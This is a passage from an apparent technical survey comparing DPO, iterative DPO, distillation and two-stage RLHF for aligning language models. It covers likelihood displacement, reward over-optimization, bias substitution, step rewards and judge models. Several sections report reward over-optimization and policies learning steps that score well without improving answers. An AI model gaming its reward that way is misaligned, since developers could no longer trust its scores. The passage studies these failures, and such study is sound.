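| $t$ | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 33% | 12% | 55% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 8% | 1% | 91% | 0.13 |
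| 3 | 1% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.05 |

The loss falls steadily, and for any $t$ above zero the implied reward ranks A above B, yet the policy almost stops producing A. An explicit reward with the same shared parameter would also overrate C, so reinforcement learning would favour C too. The difference is that reinforcement learning would sample C and include it in the KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues ran a small simulation with eight prompts, eight responses and preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 11% to 23%. The explicit reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but the KL penalty in PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard RLHF algorithm) kept their probability low in the trained policy.

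### Benchmarks from 2024

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods using two models that are now old, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for dialogue tasks and Code Llama with 34 billion for programming tasks.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not reported | 34.2% | 44.4% |
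| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The DPO policy's 0% is the most extreme result. After one epoch of training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the policy wrote many meaningless fragments of code.

Their safety experiment comes closer to testing coverage. A model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO brought its own responses closer to the data and raised the share to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO on the model's own responses raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO, though PPO's responses scored as more helpful.

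These comparisons favour PPO in two ways. On APPS, PPO solved only 18.0% of introductory problems before Xu and colleagues improved its batch size and other settings, so its final lead partly reflects careful tuning. On both programming tasks, PPO's reward came from running the code rather than from a learned reward model.

### When chosen responses become less likely

In the three-response example, the chosen response A loses probability while DPO's loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a drop in the average log probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

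In the paper's one-prompt experiments, the probability of the chosen token fell by 21 to 96 percentage points. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and forms of "Yes" became more likely. "No" and "Never" are close in meaning, like "Sure" and "Yes" in the earlier case.

For longer responses, the paper predicts displacement from hidden representations. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the representations at every position of the chosen and rejected response. The CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) is

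$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means the network represents the two responses more similarly. Among groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, those with higher scores had larger drops in the probability of the chosen responses, while low-scoring groups had gains. The number of edits separating the two texts didn't predict the drop.

The clearest harm appeared in safety training. Each model generated two responses to each prompt it ought to refuse, and refusals were labeled as better. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response's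 probability also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

A fall in the probability of chosen responses isn't always a problem, though. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference model gives each one third, and raters compare only the two with lower rewards. If the reward is linear in a feature that increases in equal steps, a model can infer the third reward from the other two. With $\beta=1$, the best policy then gives the responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both training responses, including the chosen one, lose probability because the unseen response is better. Song and colleagues give a similar example, although its printed reward weights need swapping for the argument to work. In their simulation with 100 responses, both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of chosen responses and raised that of the best response, which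 wasn't in the data.

Some decline in the probability of the chosen responses is almost unavoidable when the reference model has been fine-tuned on them, because they are then roughly samples from that model. The average log ratio of policy to reference probability over such samples is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which can't be positive. A decline is therefore a reason to check what the policy now produces, but it doesn't prove that training has failed.

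### Over-optimizing an explicit reward

Policies trained on explicit rewards also get worse if they are optimized far enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized responses against the proxies, and scored the results with the original "gold" model.

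As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. For example, if $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 148 responses. At a divergence of 16, the gold score would have fallen back to its starting value.

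Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the policy's gold score fell more slowly. More preference data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. Training for four epochs on the same data didn't raise the gold score, but training on four times as much data did.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues qualify the theoretical case for a KL penalty. The penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it acted like early stopping. A penalty can thus keep a policy near its data without making the reward any more accurate there. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their settings.

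### Over-optimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar curves for DPO. The team trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

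For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Many runs with a small $\beta$, which allows more drift, did best after a quarter of the first epoch. The smallest model deteriorated most. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. Models trained with IPO drifted less, and the largest showed almost no decline.

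The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. The shared rise and fall is therefore better established than any exact formula. GPT-4's judgments also measure quality less precisely than a gold reward model that defines what counts as good.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that many policies minimize the loss on any finite set of preference pairs. Some of these policies put high probability on responses that appear in none of the pairs. In a small simulated task with one preference pair, DPO and the two related losses all moved substantial probability to unseen sequences.

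### How much drift can the data support?

If over-optimization comes from limited data, more comparisons should allow the policy to move further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, put a limit on how much further. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

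$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit applies to any method that uses the comparisons, with or without an explicit reward. With 1,000 relevant comparisons ($pM=1{,}000$), the logarithm is 7.6, and a KL divergence above that can't raise the limit. With a million, the logarithm is 14.5. A thousand times as much data nearly doubles the useful KL divergence but raises the greatest possible gain by only 38%.

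An experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model measured how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons $M$, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. For a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. The results for this proxy therefore support slow growth more strongly than the exact form $\sqrt{\ln M}$. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better for the two larger proxies.

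The theorem's independence assumption is strong, because it means that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. Language models do generalize to such responses, so they might do better than the theorem's limit, or they might generalize wrongly in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and an idealized reweighting of responses, so they don't show whether the law holds for trained policies, including those trained with DPO.

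### The choice of responses to compare

Developers can change coverage by choosing which responses raters see. The mix of comparisons can change how a misspecified policy ranks responses, as in the earlier example. This mix can also change the ranking when the policy can represent any reward but preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats C 95% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits these rates. With free rewards and both responses drawn independently from one sampling distribution $\mu$, the minimum of DPO's loss satisfies

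$$\sum_j\mu_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j\mu_j\,p(i\succ j)\quad\text{for every response }i$$

The left side increases with $r_i$, so DPO ranks the responses by their average win rate against $\mu$, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win.

| Sampling of A, B and C | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 57% | 62% | B |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 56% | 50% | A |

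The same is true of an explicit reward with a free value for each response. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove similar results for IPO. When one response beats every other, no fixed sampling distribution always makes IPO rank it first, but a distribution chosen for the particular preferences can.

In some training setups, each round's policy generates the next round's responses and helps set the next reference model. The policy can then oscillate indefinitely if preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, or collapse onto a single response if preferences have a consistent order.

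Replacing the reference model with the latest policy every round is especially risky. Suppose the original reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, one response has a reward 1 higher than the other, and $\beta=1$. If the reference model stays the same, exact DPO gives the better response a probability of 73% after every round. If each round's policy becomes the next reference model, the odds multiply by $e$ every time, and the probability reaches 99.3% after five rounds. This happens even though the reward is correct, because the policy is no longer kept close to a fixed reference model.

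Chen and colleagues prove that IPO converges if the reference model stays close enough to a fixed one, updates are mild enough, and fewer responses come from the current policy. They report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO. Their experiments applied the update equations to preference tables, each built from human ratings of four responses, so they didn't include the errors of a trained language model.

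### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Many mitigations target a known flaw in a reward, such as a preference for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that correcting one flaw can redirect optimization towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model and added a penalty for length. Responses became shorter but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

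Lamparth and colleagues prove that successfully correcting a bias, shifting to another bias and harmfully overcorrecting can produce identical scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluator knows the true rewards. Evaluators can distinguish these outcomes by testing responses from the optimized policy, provided that they also track other possible biases. The proof covers both explicit rewards and DPO. None of the 30 published mitigation papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

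### Errors in the reward and errors in optimization

Gao and colleagues offer a useful way to separate the two. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. When optimization selects for a high proxy score, the expected share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

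If the true reward and the estimation error have equal variance, half the apparent gain is real. The true reward then grows more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. For it to fall, there must be another problem, most likely errors that grow as responses become less like the training data. Over-optimizing an explicit reward therefore requires both an estimation error and enough optimization to reach the responses where it occurs.

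Some failures come from optimization alone. In PPO's early results on APPS, for example, the policy got worse even though its reward came from running the code. Another example is collapse when the reference model is constantly reset.

For DPO, the division is less obvious because the policy and the reward are the same object. Any DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implied reward, by the definition of that reward. In the three-response example at $t=2$, the implied reward scores A 2 points higher than B, which the data support, but it also scores C 4 points higher than A, although no comparison involves C. If C is a bad response, the policy fails because the reward estimate for C is wrong. Catastrophic likelihood displacement is the same kind of estimation error, although it may not affect ranking accuracy on the training pairs.

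Classical estimation theory covers only part of this error. In the bound by Song and colleagues, it could help predict $\varepsilon$, the average error on responses like those in the data, but not the coverage constant that multiplies $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The theory of covariate shift doesn't supply that constant either, because it takes the test distribution as given. Here the test distribution depends on the reward's mistakes, since training makes overrated responses more common.

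Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues show that a good estimate on the preference data may reveal little about the policy. For DPO, the implied reward's ranking accuracy had almost no relationship with the policy's win rate. For IPO, the relationship was weak and disappeared among models of the same size.

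## Which alignment pipeline should one choose?

Since ranking accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to the policy, developers need experiments that change one part of a pipeline and then compare the resulting policies. There are five main pipelines to choose from:

| Pipeline | Source of the training signal | Fresh responses from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original preference labels | No |
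| Distillation | An explicit reward model's probabilities for the original pairs | No |
| Iterative DPO | A labeller's choices among new responses | Yes |
| Two-stage RLHF | An explicit reward model's scores | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge or a check | A written verdict, or the result of running a program | Yes |

Pipelines that generate fresh responses take longer to run because generating text is slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places online DPO, which generates new pairs at every step, between DPO and PPO in complexity. Unlike DPO, online DPO needs a reward model, but it does not need PPO's value head, an extra output that predicts future reward.

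### Explicit and implied labels in iterative DPO

In iterative DPO, a labeller picks the best and worst of the policy's new responses. The labeller can be an explicit reward model or the implied reward of a policy already trained with DPO. Swapping one for the other shows how much the choice of reward matters in practice.

Lin and colleagues made this swap with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B. They trained both rewards on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds on a different set of prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

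| | Explicit labels | Implied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| After offline DPO | 10.09% | 10.09% |
| After one round | 13.56% | 11.02% |
| After two rounds | 13.86% | 11.13% |

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. After three rounds, the policy's average win rate was 72.69% with explicit labels and 66.76% with implied labels, compared with 63.26% for offline DPO. Implied labels improved on DPO in both experiments, but only by about 28% as much as explicit labels did in the earlier experiment and 37% as much in this one.

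Both experiments used small models. In the second, an explicit reward model also supplied the true preferences and scored the final policies, which may have favoured explicit reward models as labellers. Still, the two experiments agreed despite using different datasets and evaluators, which is good evidence for labelling with an explicit reward model.

A labeller that is separate from the policy can still be a poor one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares a dedicated reward model with a weak teacher that had worked well for labelling a fixed dataset. Both had about half a billion parameters and were used to train Qwen2.5-3B. In online training, the weak teacher did much worse. The policy's new responses differed noticeably from the chosen responses in the original data, and the paper suggests updating the labeller as the policy changes.

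Implied rewards can also be useful without labelling anything. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a 3-billion-parameter model before and after preference training to generate data for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It favours tokens with a high value of

$$(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}}+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{after}}$$

The first term is the implied reward for one token, up to scale. At $\alpha=1$, the formula gives ordinary sampling from the trained model. Responses generated with $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 consistently beat those generated with larger values. The method excludes tokens that the trained model considers very unlikely, so the implied reward is only used to rank plausible continuations, which is much easier than ranking arbitrary text.

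### Distilling an explicit reward into the policy

If much of the benefit of iterative DPO comes from the explicit reward model, a developer may be able to get some of it without generating new responses. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization), first fits an explicit reward model to the preference pairs. For each pair, that model gives a probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response really is better. The policy then trains towards the target

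$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

using the loss

$$-t\ln\sigma(m)-(1-t)\ln\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

where $m$ is the chosen response's lead in implied reward. With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling however large the lead becomes. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the target is 0.85 and the loss is lowest at a lead of 1.73, so the policy has no reason to push the two responses further apart. With $\alpha=0$ the policy trusts the reward model completely, and a $\hat p$ below 0.5 reverses the human label.

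Distillation can help because a single label is a noisy estimate of the preference probability. If raters prefer a response 70% of the time, the label is right in only 70% of cases, while an accurate model outputs 0.7 every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on the true probabilities gives a loss whose variance is no higher than that from training on labels. However, $\hat p$ contains errors, and the bound they prove includes a penalty proportional to $1-\alpha$ times the average error. Distillation therefore helps only if the explicit reward model is accurate enough.

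The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, and some of the labels were also flipped to test how each method coped with noise. The table averages the policy's win rates against the starting model and against the chosen responses in the dataset. Reward regression is an earlier form of distillation that fits the implied reward differences to the explicit ones by squared error.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours, no flips |
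|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% | 0.92 |
| Reward regression | 64.59% | 55.26% | 37.83% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% | 2.67 |

Without flips, DP3O improved on DPO half as much as iterative DPO did and added a little over a third as much time. Iterative DPO was nearly 5 points ahead of DP3O, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. Most of that lead came from comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses, which iterative DPO beat 61% of the time and DP3O beat 53% of the time.

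The size of the remaining signal helps explain the collapse at 45%. Flipping a share $\epsilon$ of labels multiplies every preference's distance from 50% by $1-2\epsilon$. This factor is 0.4 when 30% of labels are flipped and 0.1 at 45%, where an 80% preference becomes 53%. Detecting a signal one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons.

Iterative DPO then treats the resulting reward model's predictions as certain. By the third round, its policy beat the starting model only 17% of the time. Uninformative labels alone would probably have left it closer to 50%, so the reward model may have learned a systematically wrong preference that each round reinforced. DP3O at least passes on the reward model's uncertainty. Few real datasets are this noisy, but this result is a good reason to check a labeller before the first round.

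DP3O also scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with larger models. Its length-controlled win rate was 17.6%, compared with DPO's 15.1%, for Mistral-7B, and 19.3%, compared with 18.2%, for Llama-3-8B. However, the DPO figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in the setup may explain part of these gains. Both methods also made the models worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 43.3% with DP3O and to 38.7% with DPO.

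### Using ratings as well as preferences

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response was. UltraFeedback, for example, includes ratings by GPT-4. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the rating gap to DPO's loss without training a reward model:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two ratings, and a smaller $\beta_1$ means trusting the ratings more. A pair with a large $\Delta$ keeps changing the policy until the lead $m$ is correspondingly large.

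Ratings help most where preferences are nearly unanimous. With a reward difference of 5, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150, and with a difference of 6, about one in 400. Telling these cases apart takes hundreds of comparisons, while one good rating might be enough. This is why the known guarantees for DPO contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues' guarantees avoid that factor if the ratings are accurate, and they tolerate some error in the ratings. Two of their methods had higher win rates than DPO and the other methods tested, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

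### Two-stage RLHF and DPO on the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared full two-stage RLHF with DPO on five preference datasets. Every policy started from Tülu 2 13B, which is built on the now outdated Llama 2. The table gives the average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
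| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, but only by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across a wider set of preference datasets. A developer choosing between better data and a more complicated algorithm should probably start with the data.

PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena data, where DPO's safety score dropped sharply. Its average lead of 2.9 points on coding is more convincing because PPO led on all five datasets. DPO was 2.5 points better on average on truthfulness. PPO differs from DPO in using an explicit reward, fresh responses and a different optimizer, so the comparison is useful for choosing a pipeline but doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

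Ivison and colleagues then trained PPO policies with four different reward models. "Mixed" data combine several preference datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | GSM8K accuracy after PPO | Average over all benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

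The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the policy with the lowest average score. The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback helped with mathematics but hardly changed the overall average. Four reward models are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a benchmark score is a poor basis for choosing a larger reward model.

### Reward models that keep their language head

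An explicit reward model's new scoring layer starts from random values, and early in training its gradients can damage the representations that the network learned from text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original next-token layer next to the new one and train both on the same hidden representations:

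$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a text-generation loss. The version that worked most reliably trains the model to give the chosen response a high probability. Only the scoring layer produces the reward.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on two amounts of data from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same source and on two other sets of human judgements.

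| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With a tenth of the data, the regularized model almost matched the standard model in distribution and beat it on both other test sets. A reward model with a frozen network did worst, reaching 63.8% in distribution with 400,000 pairs. So the pretrained representations needed some adjustment, but too much seems to have hurt. Taking the average or minimum of three standard reward models also worked well and did slightly better on MT-Bench with the larger training set, but it takes three times as much training. Yang and colleagues also report improvements for 7-billion-parameter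 reward models, with larger improvements when data were limited.

This design resembles the classical blends of generative and discriminative training. The text-generation loss is generative because it models the chosen response itself, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The loss helped more on unfamiliar data, and in distribution it helped more when there were fewer pairs, as one would hope from a generative term. However, it covers only chosen responses, so it isn't a full joint likelihood, and the improvement may come just from protecting the representations. In either case, an explicit reward model can use a generative signal without depending on exact wording the way the policy-implied reward does.

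### Rewards for individual steps

One clear practical advantage of the policy-implied reward is that it divides a response's reward among its tokens. Adding up the token rewards in one line of a proof gives a score for that line. A process reward model also scores intermediate steps, but it normally needs people or a separate procedure to label them.

For the ideal policy in DPO's derivation, these partial sums have a precise meaning. Let $s$ be a partial response, and add up the ideal policy's probabilities for all responses that start with $s$. This gives

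$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)}=V(s)-V(x),\qquad V(s)=\beta\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid s\big]$$

where $V(x)$ is the value before the response begins. Suppose a correct solution has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.5$. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, $V(x)$ is 0.41. A step that raises its chance of success to 60% raises the value to 0.79, so the step's reward is 0.38. A step that cuts the chance to 5% has a reward of −0.27. The policy could therefore learn which steps are useful from labels on final answers alone, provided that training gets close to the ideal policy.

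*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested this by training models on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. The models then chose among candidate solutions to problems from MATH, a competition math dataset. Adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems, and training on step labels brought no further improvement. A cross-entropy loss on single solutions also worked well with less data than DPO needed, so developers don't have to form pairs.

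Only one of these models became better at solving problems, and it was the worst at choosing solutions. A model can therefore be a useful scorer but a disappointing policy, which is a good reason to keep the two roles separate.

PRIME (2025) uses implied step rewards during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, it learns these rewards online from outcome labels and combines them with the outcome reward. Learning online matters because it lets the model that supplies the rewards adapt to the policy's new responses. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents, which take actions over many turns. Its method trains on pairs of whole trajectories with a DPO-style loss and uses the previous policy as the reference model. The stated advantage over PRIME is that the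 method isn't limited to tasks with a pass-or-fail outcome.

Step rewards are not always worth adding. Liu and colleagues found in their survey that step rewards often help with choosing or searching among solutions, but that outcome rewards sometimes work better in online reinforcement learning. Errors in step rewards can add up, and a policy can learn to produce steps that score well without improving the answer.

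### Judges and checkable rewards

If a program can verify an answer, that part of the task needs no learned reward. Unit tests can check code, and a program can compare a mathematical result with a known solution. Such checks don't depend on wording or preference data. However, they usually give feedback only at the end, and they can't assess whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good.

Judge models are an option for these open-ended tasks. In Liu and colleagues' survey, judges typically outperformed explicit reward models built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially at choosing among candidates. A judge's accuracy was also closely related to its base model's reasoning ability. Judges can also learn from written comments. For example, *RRC* (2026) trains judges on 40,500 preference examples that include people's explanations, which the Bradley–Terry loss cannot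 use. The main drawback is speed, since a judge may write a long analysis for every response.

Small judges can be poor. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter judge's preferences as the truth, Zhang and colleagues also tested judges built on Gemma-2B:

| Source of preferences | Accuracy | Win rate of the distilled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| Judge after training | 68.3% | 74.8% |
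| Judge with a prompt only | 52.2% | 70.4% |

The prompted judge was barely more accurate than guessing, yet the policy trained on its labels still beat the starting model 70% of the time. This suggests that the win rate isn't very sensitive to label quality, so the accuracy figures are more informative. Developers can also now use much stronger judges than this 2-billion-parameter model.

In two recent projects, judges apply criteria written for each prompt instead of giving a single overall verdict. *MatrixReward* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B with a 35-billion-parameter judge that uses three to five criteria per prompt. The same judge then evaluates the trained policy on all four benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell better writing from adaptation to the judge's preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines such criteria with programs that check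 hard constraints, and this combined reward improved Qwen3-30B-A3B on every benchmark tested. This split seems sensible because a program can count whether a response stays under 200 words, so the judge doesn't have to estimate it.

### How one developer uses DPO

DPO is still used for very large models, though not always as a replacement for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters built models for legal, tax and news work from open-weight Qwen models, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. The company trained the models further on text, then applied DPO in two stages, followed by reinforcement learning.

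They give two reasons for this order. Fixed preference pairs take fewer resources than reinforcement learning on fresh responses to teach things like output format and how the model should identify itself. They also tried starting with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, but it quickly damaged the model's general abilities, while DPO preserved them better. The first DPO stage covers a broad mix of tasks. The second trains on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, counting the earlier steps of a task as well as the response, to prepare the model for research with search tools.

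This version of DPO adds a loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which counters likelihood displacement. The loss has a high weight for data with one correct answer or format and a low weight for matters of style. This version also divides the implied reward by the number of tokens. For example, a 200-token response with an average log ratio of 0.020 has a sum of 4, and a 400-token response with an average of 0.015 has a sum of 6. The longer response therefore ranks first by sum but second by average.

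In this pipeline, judge models compare candidate responses from several models, often using a reference answer or an expert-written source document, and the implied reward labels none of the data. To limit favouritism, the general-purpose data exclude candidates from the judge's own model family. DPO's weakness at ranking reworded answers therefore matters less here, because the policy learns from another model's labels and later reinforcement learning can correct some of the policy's errors.

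The first DPO stage improved multilingual tasks by 9.1% and reasoning by 5.1%, but coding fell by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%. The mix of training data again mattered. A mixture chosen by hand gave a score of 0.20 on the team's combined metric, and an automated search for better proportions raised it to 0.70. The best mixture for the smaller model would have done worse than the hand-chosen one on the larger model, so settings from small experiments may not carry over.

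*OffSeeker* (2026) also uses offline DPO to save money, here when training research agents that need many searches for each attempt. It samples several attempts per task, pairs the two best with the two worst, and trains on about 21,000 such pairs. Both projects treat DPO as a cheap way to use preferences that something else has already judged, though two projects don't establish what most developers do.

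### Matching the pipeline to the conditions

The table gives a starting point for each situation, along with the largest model in the main supporting evidence.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main evidence | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preference data | Explicit reward model with a text-generation loss | Yang and colleagues | 7B |
| About 30% of labels flipped | Distillation | Zhang and colleagues | 2.8B |
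| Responses in new wording | Explicit reward model or judge as labeller | Razin and colleagues | 8B |
| Code with usable tests | Reinforcement learning on test results | Xu and colleagues | 34B |
| New domain without a check | Test both rewards before choosing | Razin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues | 8B |
| Policy likely to drift far from the data | Fresh responses with explicit labels | Xu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues | 7B |
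| Reward model much weaker than the policy | DPO, or a stronger judge | Shi and colleagues | 0.8B |
| Little compute | Offline DPO, perhaps before a short run of reinforcement learning | Chen and colleagues | 397B |
| Ample compute and general chat data | Two-stage RLHF | Ivison and colleagues | 13B |

The recommendations on noisy labels and weak reward models are based on experiments with models under 3 billion parameters, so they are the most likely to change at larger scale. The row on little compute has by far the largest model, but Thomson's developers didn't report a full comparison with the other pipelines, so it is evidence that the approach works, not that it is the best one.

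Some of these conditions conflict. A developer may have noisy labels, which are a reason to avoid iterative DPO, and also expect the policy to drift, which is a reason to use it. It would be sensible to improve the labels or distil from an explicit reward model first, and to begin iterative rounds only once the reward model ranks the policy's own responses well.

Capacity is the hardest condition to judge in advance. In theory, the better method depends on whether the reward model or the policy model is misspecified, but developers can't observe this directly. They can train reward models of two sizes on the same preference pairs and see whether the larger one is more accurate on the policy's responses. If it is, the smaller one was probably too weak, or at least learned less from the same data.

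Offline DPO also needs a careful choice of $\beta$, which adds to the work of using it. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that standard DPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was highest at a $\beta$ of about 0.02 and much lower at smaller values. Weighting tokens differently kept training stable at 0.002. The best value will differ between models, so a comparison that runs DPO at a single $\beta$ may understate how well it performs.

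### Tests to run before using an implied reward as a labeller

Using an implied reward as a labeller saves training a separate reward model. To find out whether the saving is worthwhile, a developer can train an explicit reward model on the same pairs as a baseline, tune both, and run the following tests:

1. **Paraphrased pairs.** Reword both responses in each held-out pair while keeping the meaning, and check a sample by hand. Vary the opening words, so that the paraphrases don't happen to start like the rejected training responses.
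2. **Translated pairs.** Translate both responses into languages that the policy will encounter. Translation and paraphrasing can affect the implied reward differently, so one test doesn't replace the other.
3. **Fresh responses.** Sample new responses from the current policy to held-out prompts, and get labels from people or a strong judge. Repeat this after each round, because the policy's responses will change.
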